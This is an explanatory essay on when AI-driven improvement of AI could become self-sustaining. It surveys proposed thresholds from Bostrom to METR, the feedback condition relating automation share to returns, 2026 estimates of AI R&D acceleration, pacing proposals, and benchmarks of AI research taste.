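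In *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, laid out his reasoning. He expected that AI research would not get harder around human level and that more effort would go into it. A human-level system would therefore reach crossover within minutes to years, and its growing ability would then speed up its own improvement. Grace did not think the argument held. More people may well work on a promising system, but projects often attract more effort without coming to rival the rest of the world. Hanson had raised the same difficulty. A project draws on chips, software and ideas from everywhere else, so to depend mainly on itself it would have to match the capacity of all its suppliers.

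Yudkowsky replied that an AI can use its discoveries to make itself larger, faster or better designed, whereas people have never been able to do this to their own brains. He also pointed out that early humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because improvements in human brains could not spread to chimpanzees. An AI project might pull ahead in the same way if it kept its methods secret, or if its design was too unusual for others to copy. But he granted that chess programs had progressed faster once their developers shared code, which moved him partway towards Hanson's view.

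Hanson and Grace give good reasons to doubt that a single system would soon outdo everyone else, but much less reason to doubt that an explosion could start, because many AI systems could improve one another and share what they find. Yudkowsky also describes this possibility. Crossover would then come when AI systems together do more than people to improve AI, even if no single system surpasses a person. Machines well below human level could reach that point only if the work of many weak researchers can add up to the work of a good one.

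## Which starting points are proposed now, and has AI reached them?

Most recent proposals, like Bostrom's crossover, define the threshold by how much of AI research can be automated, whether or not any system is as intelligent as a person. This makes partial automation relevant, where AI does some of the research tasks and people do the rest.

### From a machine's level to its share of the work

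Tom Davidson made an early version of this change while working for Open Philanthropy. His *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) asked whether human-level AI would arrive suddenly or only after years of nearly as capable AI. In his model, AI's abilities rise continuously with the computing power used to train it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives his forecast as about three years from AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Davidson measures takeoff from the 20% mark. AI would already be helping with research by then, and growing spending on chips would still drive much of the progress afterwards, so the mark is neither the point where AI first contributes to its own development nor the point where growth becomes self-sustaining.

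*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) puts the starting point much later, at AI that can do all of AI research and development, from choosing the questions to testing the finished system. Eth and Davidson argue that such AI could set off runaway software progress even if nobody added any chips. They intend this threshold to mark self-sustaining growth, and the help that AI already gives researchers comes before it.

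*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in 2025, uses a starting point in between. Its *Takeoff Forecast* begins with a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The forecasters estimated how long people alone would take to get from each milestone to the next, then shortened that time to allow for AI's help. They expected a superhuman coder to speed up algorithmic progress fivefold, so a step that would take people five years would take a year or less.

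The superhuman coder therefore comes after the first feedback, but people might still have to decide what to work on. In the online exchange *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a critic of the scenario complained that it was unclear how many skills the term "superhuman coder" covered. The scope matters because a coder that can also tell which experiments are worth running is nearly a researcher.

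The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (revised December 2025) has an "Automated Coder" that can take over all of a project's coding, and it assumes less speed-up before full automation than the earlier version did. What happens next depends heavily on how fast AI acquires research taste, which is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran the model 10,000 times with settings that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project chose in August 2026. In 51% of the runs, better taste was enough by itself to make each doubling of AI's contribution come faster than the last. On those settings, automating all the coding has about an even chance of leading to a runaway by this route.

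The model's dates depend heavily on whether the length of the tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that the parameter for this can move the Automated Coder's date from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has 8 parameters instead of 33, and its milestone is the automation of a given share of AI R&D.

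### When does growth sustain itself?

Eth and Davidson's argument depends on how quickly software improvements get harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the amount of research done.

If r is 1.5 and the first doubling of cumulative effort takes a year, efficiency rises in that year by a factor of 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.8. The second doubling needs twice as much new work as the first, but research now runs 2.8 times as fast, so it takes about eight and a half months. The third takes six months. If r were 1, every doubling would take a year, and if r were below 1, each would take longer than the one before. So growth accelerates only if r is greater than 1. In this argument r plays the same role as the proportionality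 thesis in Chalmers's, with the advantage that people can try to measure it.

Suppose AI supplies only a share, a, of the research input, and more work by AI can make up for less by people. If a is one half, a 10% increase in AI's output raises total research input by 5%, so the feedback from better software is half as strong as it would be if AI supplied all the input. Growth accelerates if a × r is greater than 1, so with r = 1.5, a must exceed two thirds.

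In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. The table shows how much the outcome depends on the value of r within that range.

| r | Second doubling of effort if AI does everything and the first takes 12 months | Share of research input AI must supply for growth to accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 18 months | No share is enough |
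| 1.2 | 10 months | More than 83% |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | More than 67% |
| 3.6 | 2 months | More than 28% |

On this measure, crossover is at 50%. Acceleration begins well before crossover if r is 3.6, but if r is 1.2, AI can do four fifths of the work without setting off lasting acceleration. No percentage of automation can serve as the threshold until someone establishes the value of r. Davidson and Houlden say that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on one set of estimates from 2024, so the published estimates of r are less independent than they look.

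The share a is a share of what moves research forward, which could be very different from the share of code that AI writes. If AI writes 90% of the code in a laboratory where experiments are the main limit on progress, a may still be small.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition of the same kind by adding up two effects. An improvement in algorithms changes how hard the next one is to find, and it also makes AI more capable, which adds to the research. They write the condition as

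ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, Ȧ is the rate at which it improves, and C is the capability of the AI. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity that results from a 1% change in the second. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1% in total, with human labour and computing power held fixed. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the first term has been well below 1, so the second term, AI's own contribution, would have to make up the difference.

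Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's argument on the grounds that diminishing returns could prevent an explosion. They also point out that the elasticities can change, so an acceleration that sustains itself this year might not do so later. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time, which is much stricter than Good's usage.

### Work that AI cannot take over

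The condition a × r > 1 assumes that AI's work can replace people's. If some tasks still need people, those tasks limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The other 10 days remain, so the project can go at most ten times as fast. Automating 99% of the work would raise that limit to a hundred times. Automating the last few tasks can therefore add more speed than automating all the earlier ones, which is a good reason for Eth and Davidson to put their threshold at full automation.

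Computing power may be another limit. Eth and Davidson consider two obstacles: training a system from scratch takes months, and testing an algorithm often requires expensive experiments. They conclude that there are possible ways around both. Cunningham and colleagues leave the question more open. If capable AI and computing power for experiments are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, a fixed stock of chips would weaken the loop as the AI improved.

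Estimates of this effect vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and takes the AI Futures Project's model to imply a figure of about eight. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had estimated that doubling progress through higher productivity would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about a fortyfold increase. Because the estimates differ so much, readers can infer little about how much faster AI is improving from a report that AI has made engineers four times as productive.

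### How strong is the feedback in late 2026?

AI was contributing to its own improvement by May 2025, when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results with an automatic test, and repeats the process on the best versions. It found a 23% faster way to do one of the calculations used in training Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is literally recursive self-improvement, but a 1% cut would shorten a three-month training run by less than a day.

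By late 2026 the effect was much larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When it included models from all developers, the speed-up was 1.4 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

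If AI's help stayed at a constant level, progress would settle at the doubled pace rather than keep accelerating. METR's figures allow a rough comparison with the threshold. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI supplies 0.8 of the current 2, or 40%. If that is also its share of research input, a × r is 0.6 when r is 1.5, and r would have to exceed 2.5 for growth to sustain itself. The estimate is crude because the earlier pace already included some help from AI, and a share of progress isn't quite the same as a share of input.

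Cunningham and colleagues reached a similar answer with a different method. They measured AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and calculated that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. They estimated the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents came into use, based on the speed-ups that AI engineers reported. That figure had been rising, and they did not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

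AI models may already have crossed some of the companies' own warning thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legal speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

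In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the offer absurdly small. He supposes for the sake of argument that a runaway would take six more generations of Claude, in which case the two-week waits would add up to only 84 days. Older models can keep doing research during each wait, so it delays only the extra help from the new model. Two weeks is a small part of a three-month generation, but it would matter more if generations shrank to a few weeks, as they might once growth sustained itself.

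### Above experts at some tasks and below them at others

Whether AI can take over the remaining research depends on which tasks are left. Jaffe and Sherburn tested experiment design separately from coding. They gave 20 models eight research problems, including choosing training data and defending models against hostile prompts. The model under test planned each experiment and drew the conclusions, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same AI coder and the same limit on computing time.

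The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, however much computing they used, had doubled only every 14.6 months and had not accelerated, so the recent gain is mostly in reaching a good answer sooner.

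Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that were quick and easy to score, unlike many in real research. When they hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency roughly halved, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. An AI grader found no method with a genuinely new component in 540 of the models' final submissions. It found none in the experts' submissions either, so the test provides little evidence about whether AI is less inventive than people.

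Better experimental taste could be enough to close the gap that Cunningham and colleagues found, but that depends on how much spending still goes to human researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if AI directed every experiment and no money went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself over most of the range of returns that Cunningham and colleagues think plausible. If a third of the spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

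None of this tests whether AI can choose good problems, because the researchers supplied the problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer. It asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed strong preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. The margin of error was about ten percentage points, so even the best score is weak evidence of any judgement. However, the test is biased towards people, because a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

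Other fields show a similar pattern. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison also rewards resemblance to people, because a good idea gets no credit if nobody published it that year.

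An AI with this mix of abilities is not above human level in Good's sense, because it does not far surpass people at "all the intellectual activities". But calling it below human level would suggest that it has little to offer the best researchers, when it can run their experiments better than they can. Averaging its test scores would not show which label is right, because the average would depend on how many tests of each kind it included.

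How much such a system speeds up research also depends on who does the rest of the work. The earlier 100-day project might consist of 10 days choosing the problem and 90 days of experiments. If people choose the problem and an AI does the experiments 2.3 times as fast, the project takes 49 days, which about doubles the pace of research. If the AI also chooses the problem, instantly, but picks a worthwhile one only half as often as people do, each project takes 39 days and each useful result takes 78, so the pace rises by less than a third.
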